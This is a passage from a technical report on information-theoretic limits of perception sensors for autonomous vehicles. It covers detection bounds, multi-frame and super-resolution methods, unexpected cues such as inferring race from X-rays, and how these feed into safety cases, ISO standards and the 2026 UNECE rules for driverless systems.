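A tighter ceiling requires a realistic model of street scenes. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) explains that most ideal observers have relied on unrealistically simple image models because realistic ones were not available. A newer approach learns the statistics of the background from examples. *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks* (2026) trains a single denoising network on images without a target. If a target of known appearance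 s adds to the background, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

ln Λ(x) = ln p(x − s) − ln p(x) = −∫₀¹ s · ∇ln p(x − t·s) dt,

where p is the distribution of images without a target. The gradient ∇ln p gives the direction in which a small change would make an image more probable, and a denoising network can estimate it.

In a preliminary test on randomly generated lumpy backgrounds, this method came close to the ideal observer's performance and clearly outperformed the Hotelling observer, a standard linear detector. But a pedestrian hides the background instead of adding to it, so the formula doesn't apply directly to street scenes.

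Using a trained network as the ideal observer also poses a logical problem. If a network detects 80% of pedestrians, the ideal observer detects at least 80%, and possibly 95%. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* likewise calls such networks only approximately ideal, because researchers may develop a better one. A trained network can therefore show that a proposed ceiling is too low, but cannot prove that a ceiling is high enough.

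### From detecting to acting

Some of a car's wrong decisions matter more than others. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) proves a limit for the simplest case, a choice between two actions in two possible situations. If the wrong action causes at least a certain loss, the overlap between the sensor readings in the two situations sets a minimum expected loss for any decision rule. In the photon example, if the target is equally likely to be present or absent, a car that should brake only when it is present, and always then, would make the wrong choice at least 10% of the time.

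Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, covers a choice among many possibilities. Suppose that M possibilities are equally likely and the sensor provides I bits of information about which one is true. Any method of guessing is then wrong with a probability of at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

For example, if one of 16 doors is open and a robot's sensor provides one bit of information about which one, the robot will choose a closed door at least half the time.

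Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, extended this idea to general decisions. They were motivated by the debate over whether cars can manage with cameras alone, as Tesla maintains, or need the wider range of sensors that Waymo uses. They wanted a limit on performance that would hold for any control software and any amount of computing power. For a single decision, their theorem is

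R* ≤ D⁻¹(R⊥ | I(o; s)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as the positions of obstacles, and o is the sensor's reading.
- R* is the highest average reward that any policy can achieve, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action from a reading. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If a safe movement earns 1 and a collision earns 0, R* is the highest achievable probability of safe motion.
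- R⊥ is the highest average reward that the robot can achieve without looking, by always taking the same action.
- I(o; s) is the mutual information between the reading and the state.
- D⁻¹(q | c) is the largest probability p for which D(p‖q) is at most c, where D(p‖q) = p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D measures how much two success rates differ, in bits.

Majumdar and colleagues call the right-hand side the task-relevant information potential of the sensor. They also allow other measures of difference in place of D, and an engineer can use whichever gives the lowest limit.

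The proof compares the real case, where the policy receives readings from the scene in front of it, with an imaginary case, where the readings are unrelated to the scene and the policy can do no better on average than R⊥. The two cases differ only in the dependence between scene and reading, and I(o; s) measures the strength of that dependence. Because the reward depends on the scene and the reading, the data-processing inequality implies that the average rewards in the two cases differ by at most I(o; s), as measured by D. The upper bound is therefore the largest average reward within that distance of R⊥.

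For the robot with 16 doors, R⊥ is 1/16. With one bit of information, the theorem limits its success rate to 49%, slightly below the 50% limit from Fano's inequality.

### The depth-sensor experiment

To test the theorem, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a robot that had to pass six cylindrical obstacles placed at random about a meter ahead. The robot chose one of ten preset paths and earned a reward of 1 if it avoided a collision. Its depth sensor measured distance along several rays spread over 90°, with random errors of 0.3 m. On each ray, the sensor had a 5% chance of missing an obstacle.

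The theorem showed that with 5 rays, no policy could keep the robot safe more than 79% of the time. With 50 rays, a small neural network achieved about 86%, a rate that no software could reach with 5. Comparing one network on each sensor would not have proved this, because a failure with 5 rays might have been caused by the network rather than the sensor.

The same method showed the value of sensor accuracy and range. A network using a sensor with errors of 0.1 m beat the upper bound for any algorithm using a sensor with errors of 0.4 m. In another comparison, a network whose sensor could sense 1.5 m ahead beat the bound for a range of 0.9 m.

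If a robot had to avoid obstacles 99% of the time, the upper bound of 0.79 would rule out the 5-ray sensor. The network achieved only 0.86 with the 50-ray sensor, but that would not rule the sensor out, because another policy might do better.

### How the ceiling depends on the task and on prior knowledge

A robot's sensor matters less if the robot can do well without it. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of five positions, one of which contains lava and another the goal. The robot does not know where it starts, but moving left, right and right again takes it to the goal from any safe position. With a sensor that gives random readings, this sequence earns an average of 3.425 out of a possible 5 points. Their method gives an upper bound of 3.5 for any policy using this sensor, so the fixed sequence is nearly optimal.

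The theorem shows how the same amount of information leads to different ceilings:

| Success rate without looking | Ceiling with 0.1 bit | With 0.5 bit | With 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (one open door in 16) | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| 50% | 68% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The upper bound therefore depends on more than the sensor. It changes if obstacles tend to stand on the left, because a robot that knows this can always go right. It also changes if the robot gets a new set of paths to choose from.

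The table also shows why the theorem is hard to apply to rare events. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road on 1 in 1,000 approaches to a crossing, and the reward is 1 whenever the car correctly brakes or correctly drives on. A car that never brakes gets an average reward of 0.999. The ceiling reaches 100% with 0.0014 bits of information, about an eighth of what a perfect pedestrian sensor would provide, so a very poor sensor would pass this test. To get a useful ceiling, the engineer would have to use a set of encounters in which pedestrians are common, or give a missed pedestrian much more weight than unnecessary braking.

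### Weak points of the calculation

The depth-sensor experiment used a sensor model in which errors on different rays were independent and had a known size. If a real sensor were more accurate than its model, software could exceed the calculated ceiling. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate models to future work. Until there is a better method, a cautious engineer could calculate the ceiling for every plausible model and use the highest value.

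The calculation also requires the distribution of scenes. The simulated obstacles were equally likely to be anywhere in a strip 2 m wide and 0.2 m deep, but nobody can describe the people, vehicles and lighting on a city street so simply. For a sensor with continuous readings, the method also requires a formula for the probability of each reading in each state. This is manageable for ten distances, but for a camera with hundreds of thousands of pixels, either the state would have to include everything that affects the image or the formula would have to average over it.

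The method requires a finite list of actions. The 0.79 ceiling applies only to a robot limited to the ten preset paths, and one that could steer freely might find a safer gap. For tasks with several decisions, the method considers every possible sequence of actions. A car that chose among 10 actions ten times a second would have 10³⁰ possible sequences in three seconds.

### A newer bound for continuous control

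Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, removed the need for a finite list of actions and for rewards between 0 and 1. They calculate the lowest possible average cost, such as the squared distance from the intended path, instead of the highest reward. If the effort of steering costs nothing, their limit is

J* ≥ F_β − I/β, with F_β = −(1/β)·ln E[exp(−β·J)].

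J* is the lowest average cost that any controller can achieve with the sensor. J is the cost of a run in which the vehicle follows a fixed sequence of actions without using the sensor, and E is the average over random disturbances. The engineer uses the sequence that makes F_β smallest. I is the most information the sensor could provide during the run, measured here in natural units instead of bits. The limit holds for any positive β, so the engineer chooses the value that gives the highest limit.

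The main improvement is in the estimate of I. The older method calculates how much information a sensor would provide about a vehicle that moves without feedback. Such a vehicle could end up almost anywhere, so the estimate for a position sensor is large. A good controller keeps the vehicle near its path, so the sensor provides much less information. Pacelli and Theodorou therefore calculate the most information that a sensor could provide to a controller with a given average cost, and then the lowest cost possible with that much information. They prove that the two costs are equal at exactly one value, which is a lower bound on the cost of every controller.

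The method was tested on a simulated car that drives at constant speed around a figure eight and measures only its position. With accurate measurements, the new limit was about 10% of a standard controller's cost. The limit based on a vehicle without feedback was negative, which is useless because costs can't be negative. Part of the gap between the new limit and the standard controller's cost may reflect a weakness of the controller, since nobody knows the best possible cost for this task.

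In a simpler problem with a known best cost, the limit was more than half of that cost when the sensor noise was about 2, and more than 80% when it was about 10. These figures are weaker than they sound because, without control, the measured quantity varies by only about 0.3. The noise was therefore more than six times as large as the signal in the first case and about thirty times in the second. A sensor that poor can do little to reduce the cost, so even the best controller does not do much better than one without a sensor.

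The new limit is thus tighter for sensors that hardly help than for accurate ones. An engineer is most likely to get a useful limit for a car's camera in near darkness or dense fog, when noise hides most of the signal.

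## How an apparent sensing limit is exceeded

An information bound holds only for the recordings, scenes and sensor used to calculate it. When a system detects something thought to be undetectable, usually either it used data that the analysis left out or the limit applied only to human observers. A reviewer who knows why earlier limits failed can check a newly claimed limit for the same mistakes.

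### More frames

The 9-pixel target from the photon example has a detectability index d′ of 2.6. With one false alarm allowed in 10,000, no software can find it more than 13% of the time in a single frame. That limit does not apply to video, because over n frames with independent noise, the total signal grows by a factor of n and the noise by only √n, so d′ grows by a factor of √n.

| Frames | d′ | Targets detected |
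|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 13% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 93% |
| 10 | 8.2 | more than 99.99% |

The color camera's ceiling at night rises in the same way. Beyond the headlights, the best possible software finds about 9% of pedestrians at 69 m in one image. With four images it finds about 85%, and with ten practically all of them. A car at 100 km/h travels 9 m in the third of a second it takes to record ten images.

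To combine frames, the software has to line them up, which is difficult when the target moves along an unknown path. Astronomers have solved this problem for asteroids. A conventional search requires an asteroid to stand out in each of several images, and exposures longer than about two minutes do not help because a typical asteroid smears into a streak. In *Digital Tracking Observations Can Discover Asteroids Ten Times Fainter than Conventional Searches*, Heinze, Metchev and Trollo (2015) took many short exposures, shifted them to follow a possible path and stacked them, then repeated this for a grid of paths. When the shifts match an asteroid's path, it appears as a sharp point, and its signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the total exposure time. Eight hours of two-minute exposures give about 15 times the ratio of a single exposure. With a 0.9 m telescope, they detected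 156 unknown asteroids and 59 known ones in a single field.

Testing many paths creates more opportunities for false alarms. If software tests a million combinations of position and path, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at one in 10,000 requires a rate of one in 10 billion for each combination. This raises the detection threshold from 3.7 to 6.4 times the noise. With ten frames, the ideal observer would still detect the 9-pixel target 97% of the time.

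Averaging more frames does not reduce background variation that stays the same from frame to frame. For the pedestrian 0.2 K warmer than an uneven wall, d′ stays at 0.2 whether the camera takes one image or a thousand. But software can subtract an earlier image of the same wall without the pedestrian, which a fixed camera can take whenever nobody is there. If the wall's temperature has not changed, the only remaining noise is the sensor noise of the two images, and d′ rises to about 22.

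### Super-resolution

Extra frames can also add detail. In a single thermal image, a railing 69 m away with bars 10 cm apart looks the same as one with bars 52 cm apart. If the camera moves 4 cm sideways, the scene shifts by half a pixel, and the second image samples points halfway between those of the first. Combining the two images makes it possible to tell the railings apart. Multi-frame super-resolution uses such shifts to build a finer image. In phone cameras, the natural tremor of the user's hand provides these shifts, according to the survey *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021).

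*IR system field performance with superresolution* (Fanning, Miller and colleagues, 2007) tested super-resolution on a thermal camera with human observers and eight military targets. The range at which observers identified 70% of targets increased by about 34%, and the range for 50% by about 19%. The algorithm included other image processing, so super-resolution may not account for the whole gain. Still, a range limit based on the pixel spacing of one frame would have been too short.

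The lens sets a firmer limit. *Characteristics of infrared imaging systems that benefit from superresolution reconstruction* (2007) explains that the benefit of superresolution depends on the size and spacing of the pixels relative to the blur from the lens. The lens of our thermal camera passes detail up to 2.8 times as fine as the Nyquist limit of its pixels, so without assumptions about the scene, combining frames cannot improve resolution by more than that factor. Each pixel also averages the light across its width, which removes detail near twice the Nyquist limit, so a factor of 2 is more realistic. *Mobile Computational Photography* also gives 2 as the maximum improvement from merging frames in phones.

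Errors in the estimated shifts reduce the gain further. *Statistical performance analysis of a fast super-resolution technique using noisy translations* (2014) calculates that even doubling the resolution can leave errors above 10% at some levels of detail, no matter how many images the camera takes.

Published limits on super-resolution have had a mixed record. *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2002) proved that low-resolution images provide less and less useful information as the magnification grows. If software makes up for the missing information by assuming that the scene is smooth, large magnifications come out blurred. *Comments on "Fundamental Limits of Reconstruction-Based Superresolution Algorithms under Local Translation"* (Wang and Feng, 2006) pointed out that Lin and Shum's original paper had not fully proved its limits.

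Litterio, Lizarazo-Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Resolution with Structured Motion*, went well beyond a factor of 2. They moved a camera in precise steps, took images from 64 positions and attempted an eightfold increase in resolution. The striped overalls of a LEGO figure looked uniform in a single image, but the result showed stripes a third to a quarter as wide as the original pixels. Baker and Kanade's mathematics still holds, but Litterio and colleagues replaced the assumption of smoothness with one that favors flat areas separated by sharp edges, which suits toys and printed pages. Unlike pedestrians, their targets also stood still under fixed lighting.

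### Knowledge about the scene

Software can use information that the sensor never recorded. Suppose a faint warm shape is ten times as likely to appear in an image when a pedestrian is present as when nobody is. If the chance of a pedestrian on a stretch of motorway is 1 in 100,000, the shape raises it to about 1 in 10,000. At a school gate, where the chance is already 1 in 20, the same shape raises it to 34%. A car with a map and a clock can therefore react at the school to an image that it would rightly ignore on the motorway. A performance limit calculated for the average road doesn't hold at the school because it assumes the wrong distribution of scenes.

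Inferring that a child is probably there differs from observing the child. Burdanov, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources*, needed both observation and inference to study 139 unknown asteroids with the James Webb Space Telescope. They observed the asteroids' brightness and motion, but they could not measure distance, because even eight hours of motion fitted very different orbits. They inferred distance from the orbits of known asteroids in the same part of the sky, with a typical uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The method gave adequate distances for eight known asteroids in the same images, but it would be less reliable for an asteroid unlike its neighbors.

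Learned super-resolution adds inferred detail to the image. Baker and Kanade wrote a program that recognizes features in low-resolution images of faces or printed text and sharpens them accordingly. Its images were closer to the originals than those of earlier methods, but they called it a "hallucination" algorithm. Such methods also have limits, and *Limits of Learning-Based Superresolution Algorithms* (Lin, 2007) used the statistics of natural images to estimate the smallest average error they can achieve at each magnification.

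An average error does not show which details are wrong. Suppose a blurred character on a license plate could be an 8 or a B, and 8 is twice as common in that position. A network that restores the more likely character produces a sharp 8 every time and is wrong on one plate in three. A tester can check for this by photographing a plate with a B under the same conditions. If the output is still an 8, the network inferred the character instead of reading it from the image.

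A promise that a system cannot reveal something depends as much on what people can infer from its output as on what its sensors observe. A coarse thermal sensor that reports a fall at bed 4 does not record who fell, but anyone with the ward's bed list can find out.

### Cues that nobody counted

Radiologists have widely assumed that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The networks did well even on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers then degraded the images to see when the networks would no longer be able to predict race.

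| Chest X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original images | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | above 0.5 |

One filter removed everything except fine texture. The radiologists on the team could not tell that the filtered images were X-rays, but networks trained on such images still performed well.

The limit exceeded here was a human threshold, not an information bound. A 4 × 4 image with 256 gray levels can hold up to 128 bits, and telling three groups apart takes at most 1.6 bits, so a count of pixels or bits could not have ruled the task out.

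Gichoya and colleagues could not find the cue. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found instead that networks predicted age and sex well but race less accurately, and that the race predictions did not carry over well to other institutions. Those predictions seemed to depend on confounders, characteristics that happen to differ between groups in the data. A confounder still reveals race wherever the correlation holds, so this explanation would not justify a promise of privacy. However, a test at one hospital may not predict the result at another. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone.

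Sound can even be recovered from silent video. Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Visual Microphone*, filmed a bag of chips at 2,200 images per second while someone spoke nearby, and recovered intelligible speech from the bag's vibrations. In another test they filmed the bag through soundproof glass, from 15 feet away according to MIT News' *Extracting audio from visual information*.

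The bag moved by only a hundredth to a thousandth of a pixel. Suppose that the two sides of an edge in the image differ by 100 gray levels and that each pixel has a noise of 2 levels. A movement of 0.005 pixels changes a pixel on the edge by 0.5 levels, which is less than the noise. Averaging 10,000 such pixels reduces the noise to 0.02 levels, so the change is then 25 times the noise. Davis and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the signal-to-noise ratio of the sound grows with the movement and the square root of the number of pixels. The method still depends on the object, and a brick yielded almost no signal. Most of the laboratory tests also used loud sounds of 80 dB or more.

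An ordinary camera exceeded a second apparent limit. At 60 images per second, the Nyquist limit is 30 Hz, far too low for speech, but this assumes that the camera records each image in an instant. Many cameras instead record the rows of each image one after another, so each row samples the vibration at a slightly different time. The camera in the experiment effectively took 61,920 samples per second, with 30% of them missing because of gaps between images. Its exposure time of 1/2,000 s limited the recovered sound to about 2,000 Hz, more than 60 times the apparent limit.

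### Other channels

A second sensor can supply information that the first one lacks. In visible light, a small bright asteroid looks like a large dark one, and the possible diameters differ by a factor of 3 to 4. Burdanov and colleagues used thermal infrared instead, which determines the diameter to within about 10 to 20% if the orbit is known. They also detected asteroids only about 10 m across, whereas a visible-light survey with the Hubble telescope was complete only down to about 500 m. All their images came from 93.5 hours of observations made to study a star and its planets, not asteroids.

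If X₁ and X₂ are the recordings of two sensors and S is the scene, their combined information is

I(S; X₁, X₂) = I(S; X₁) + I(S; X₂ | X₁).

The last term is the information the second sensor adds once the first sensor's recording is known. It can be larger than the information from the second sensor alone, so a reviewer cannot get the combined limit by adding the two separate limits. For example, a figure 13 pixels tall in our thermal image could be an adult at 110 m or a 1 m child at 63 m. Radar measures the figure's distance but not its height, so it takes both sensors to show whether the figure is a child.

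The scene can also provide extra channels. A child hidden between parked cars may be reflected in a shop window or may cast a shadow onto the road. If the sun is 20° above the horizon behind a 1 m child, the shadow is 2.7 m long, and at a walking speed of 5 km/h its tip reaches the road 2 s before the child does. A vehicle coming the other way can also report the child by radio. A ceiling based only on one camera's direct view omits all of these inputs.

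### Changed hardware and settings

The installed sensor may also stop matching the model. Read noise causes most of the color camera's difficulty at night. *Quanta Burst Photography* (2020) describes merging images from a sensor that detects single photons. In one dark scene, merging ordinary images left text illegible because of read noise. If our color camera had no read noise, d′ for the pedestrian at 69 m would rise from 2.4 to 5.6, and the single-image ceiling from 9% to 97%. Single-photon sensors bring a smaller benefit in practice because they register less of the light and have more dark-current noise. They do worse than ordinary cameras in well-lit scenes with little motion.

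Changing software settings can also increase a sensor's resolution. Some commercial cameras already shift their sensors in small steps to record color better. Litterio and colleagues write that the same mechanism could in principle provide super-resolution, though this would probably require special access to the camera's controls. If a hospital's thermal sensor averaged blocks of 16 × 16 pixels before sending an image, an update that turned off the averaging would deliver 256 times as many pixels.

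A ceiling calculated from a datasheet can be too low even if nothing changes. Lynred specifies its sensor's noise as "less than 0.05 K", which is the worst buyers should expect, but a ceiling must be based on the best performance any installed unit could have. If the true noise is 0.025 K, using 0.05 K gives half the correct d′ wherever sensor noise is the only limit.

### Setting a ceiling for all the data

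None of these cases exceeds an information bound computed for the full data. Extra frames, row timings and radio messages are all part of the recording, and maps and bed lists are part of what the observer knows in advance. Engineers who still rely on such bounds therefore argue that a bound should cover everything the system receives over the whole period of use.

Suppose the difference between two patients in one image from a thermal sensor has a d′ of only 0.05. Someone who guesses from one image which patient it shows will be right 51% of the time. At 9 images per second, the sensor records about 259,000 images in an eight-hour night. If their noise were independent, combining them would raise d′ to about 25, and the guess would almost always be right. If the patient lies still and the night provides only 100 independent images, d′ is 0.5 and the guess is right 60% of the time. Any promise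 that the sensor can't identify patients therefore depends on the number of independent images, which the hospital has to measure.

A limit calculated from all the data can still miss unknown cues. To calculate how much an X-ray reveals about race, an engineer needs a model of how race affects the pixels. A model that omits the cue the networks used would give zero. The bound of 128 bits for a 4 × 4 image needs no such model, but it is too loose to rule anything out.

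A device that sends very little data avoids this dilemma. If it can produce only K different outputs during a patient's stay, and M patients are equally likely, no method can identify the patient from the output correctly more than K/M of the time. For one yes-or-no signal and 16 patients, that limit is 12.5%, whatever cues the sensor picked up. With four such signals, it rises to 100%. A signal's timing counts as part of the output, because it may reflect the patient's habits.

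Where the system must send more data, the developer can add a safety margin to the calculated ceiling and test the resulting limit by training a detector for the forbidden task. The detector has to train on the degraded data, as the networks of Gichoya and colleagues did, because one trained only on clear images may fail simply because it never learned from degraded ones. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a standard network can need about three times as much contrast as an ideal observer, as it did for Reith and Wandell's irregular textures. The margin should cover at least that gap. The tester can also add a faint artificial cue to some of the training data and check that the detector learns to find it.

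### A checklist for ceiling claims

1. Establish where the limit comes from. If it is a threshold measured on people or existing software, do not accept it as a ceiling.
2. List all the data that the system or anyone with access to its recordings could use, including raw sensor output, stored images and earlier views of the same place.
3. Recalculate the limit for the whole period of use. Ask for measurements that show which noise is independent between frames.
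4. Find out what an observer could infer without the sensor, from maps, timetables or bed lists, and include this in the ceiling.
5. Look for physical effects that the sensor records unintentionally, such as vibrations, shadows and reflections.
6. Check the sensor model against the installed device. Use the lowest noise that any unit might have, and the actual timing of its rows and exposures.
7. Identify every setting that an update could change, and require a new calculation if the frame rate, resolution, exposure or list of sensors changes.
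8. Ask for the results of a serious attempt to break the ceiling, with the size of the training set, the networks tried and the faintest artificial cue they found.
9. Have the developer state the safety margin and the test result that would make them withdraw the claim.

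## Writing the safety case and combining it with tests

A developer can combine physics and testing by calculating what the camera records in each condition and testing what the detector does with it. Both are needed because physics alone cannot show that a car detects people in time to stop for them, and tests cover only the conditions tried.

### The argument for the thermal camera

The 30-pixel threshold in this example is illustrative and comes from Chauhan and colleagues' robots. Suppose that tests on the car's detector had confirmed that it reliably finds people at least 30 pixels tall. With a delay of 0.5 s, the thermal camera would then allow these speeds:

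| Person in the car's lane | Visible height | Distance at 30 pixels | Highest speed, braking at 7 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.75 m | 48 m | 82 km/h | 64 km/h |
| Child | 1 m | 27 m | 59 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Crouching adult | 0.9 m | 25 m | 56 km/h | 44 km/h |
| Adult lying on the road | 0.4 m | 11 m | 34 km/h | 27 km/h |

The developer must decide which of these people the car has to be able to stop for. A car that allows only for standing adults could drive at 82 km/h and would hit some children. The row for a person lying down is the least reliable, because a network trained on upright people may not recognize a person on the ground at any size. The safety case needs separate tests for people lying down, or a second sensor that detects obstacles of any shape.

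If the developer designs for the child, the main claim might be: "On dry roads in clear air, at up to 59 km/h, the car stops for a person at least 1 m tall who is standing in its lane in full view, in at least 99.8% of encounters." Six narrower claims support it. The last column lists the main "defeaters", the safety engineering term for reasons why a claim might be false despite its evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
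|---|---|---|
| **Required range.** The car can stop from 59 km/h within 27 m. | Brake tests on the most slippery surface in the ODD, and measurements of the full delay | Worn tires, a downhill road, a computer that responds more slowly under load |
| **Recorded signal.** A 1 m child at 27 m spans 30 pixels and differs from the background by at least 2 K, or 28 times the noise. | Lens calibration, noise measurements on the installed camera, a survey of road and clothing temperatures | Hot asphalt, a dirty camera window, poor focus, software that shrinks the image |
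| **Detector threshold.** This software release finds at least 99.9% of people who span 30 pixels or more. | Staged encounters, sorted by height, contrast and posture | A kind of clothing or posture that the detector usually misses, a new release |
| **Demonstrated range.** The complete car confirms the child's presence by 27 m. | Track trials that record the distance at confirmation | Slow confirmation, trials that resemble one another too closely |
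| **Speed limit.** The car never drives faster than its current detection range allows. | Tests of the speed control, driving logs | A wrong estimate of slope or grip |
| **Monitoring.** The car recognizes conditions outside the analysis and slows down in time. | Trials with fog, dirt, heat and glare | A condition that the car cannot recognize, or recognizes too late |

The main claim allows the car to fail in 0.2% of encounters. The detector may cause failures in 0.1%, which leaves 0.1% for everything else, such as unrecognized fog or weak brakes. If the detector alone caused failures in 0.2%, the main claim would be false unless everything else worked perfectly.

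The developer must also count confirmation time exactly once. Suppose the detector first finds the child in an image taken at 27 m, and the software needs another 0.3 s to confirm the detection. If the 0.5 s delay does not include this time, the safe speed is 53 km/h instead of 59 km/h.

After a new software release, the developer has to retest the detector threshold and the demonstrated range. The signal calculation makes each trial more useful because it shows when different targets span the same number of pixels. A child at 27 m and an adult at 48 m both span 30 pixels, for example, so trials with one provide some evidence about the other. How much depends on whether the detector responds to both in the same way, which the developer can check with fewer trials.

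### From missed frames to crashes

A safety case also has to connect detection errors to the harm they cause. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that earlier proposals lacked this step. One proposal included a sample claim about crashes per million miles and a second claim about the share of images in which a network correctly identified traffic lights, but no argument connecting the two.

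Their template starts from a hazardous situation, such as approaching a stopped car, and works out which sequences of detection errors would cause a crash. It then bounds the probability of a crash by multiplying three quantities:

P(crash) ≤ P(situation) × P(dangerous errors | situation) × P(crash | situation and errors).

Every step above the test results is a mathematical deduction, so uncertainty enters only through those results. The developer can break the error probability down further by conditions such as rain or crowding, which affect perception but not the car's dynamics.

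Salay and colleagues worked through an example with a lidar detector on a car driving at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten frames per second, and the tracking software loses a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Physical analysis and simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 s, or five frames, could make a crash unavoidable. A crash can therefore become unavoidable only if the detector misses a stopped car in at least 14 of the 55 frames in the longest approach.

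They estimated the miss rate per frame from the KITTI driving dataset and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval to allow for sampling error:

| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with allowance for error | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. The detector did slightly better in them, so the high figure comes from having only 67 crowded frames. If 1,479 crowded frames had given the same 4.5% miss rate, the overall bound would have fallen to about a ninth of its value without any change to the detector. The developer can therefore use the argument to see where more testing would help most.

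The final bound is a probability of only 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, but it allows a crash every 5,000 km, because the car processes 36,000 frames an hour and Salay and colleagues assumed one stopped car every 500 m. That is about 170 times the rate of reported crashes in Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark. The true rate could be far lower, because the calculation assumes that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash. A safety case should still express its result per kilometer or per encounter, so that readers can compare it with something familiar.

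The example also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for an unusual car, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed 1 in 1,000 stopped cars in this way, the chance of a dangerous sequence would rise from 1 in 10,000 approaches to about 11 in 10,000. For the same reason, tests of our thermal camera should count encounters rather than images.

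### Where the claims fit in the standards

The established car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. A thermal camera that cannot distinguish a person from hot asphalt has no fault, so this hazard falls under ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Under ISO 21448, developers identify performance limitations and the triggering conditions that turn them into dangerous behavior. Here, low thermal contrast limits the camera's performance, and a hot afternoon is the triggering condition.

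Engineers can use the signal calculation to find triggering conditions systematically, by taking each quantity in it (size, temperature difference, blur, noise, loss in the air) and listing everything on the road that could make it worse. Salay and colleagues recommend a similar method called CV-HAZOP, in which analysts model each stage of a vision system and use a list of guide words to work out how something could disturb it. Neither method finds hazards that arise after perception, such as software that recognizes a pedestrian but does not respond.

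ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. Evidence about the detector threshold fits naturally there. UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for highly automated cars without a framework like UL 4600.

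The most detailed free guidance on structuring the argument is the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). It divides the main claim into two claims, that the system is safe enough within its defined operating context and that it remains safe enough outside that context. The second claim requires evidence that the system recognizes the boundary, crosses it safely and has a low-risk way to behave beyond it. A safety case for our car that covered only clear air would be incomplete even if the ODD excluded fog, because fog can form during a journey.

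Hawkins and colleagues also mark where developers must separately justify their confidence in a claim, such as the claim that their list of hazardous scenarios is complete. Their guidance does not define "sufficiently safe", so developers need a definition from elsewhere before they can judge whether a figure such as 99.8% meets it.

### What the UN's new rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted a framework for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine these procedures.

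The framework consists of a UN Regulation, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft technical regulation, explains that each country would implement it through its own rulemaking. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the safety case, supported by virtual, track and road tests, must show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.

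The older UN Regulation No. 157 gives formulas and speeds for particular maneuvers. The new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain. A developer would therefore have to derive and defend a figure such as 27 m.

The overall standard requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver and does not presume any one approach is better. This flexibility suits an argument from physics, but two authorities could reach different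 conclusions about the same case. The guidance is meant to reduce such differences, but it was still a draft when officials scheduled it for discussion in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

Test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet credibility criteria. If a developer uses simulated fog, it makes sense to compare the simulated loss of contrast with measurements in real fog.

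The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to its contracting parties on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

### Concentrating trials near the limit

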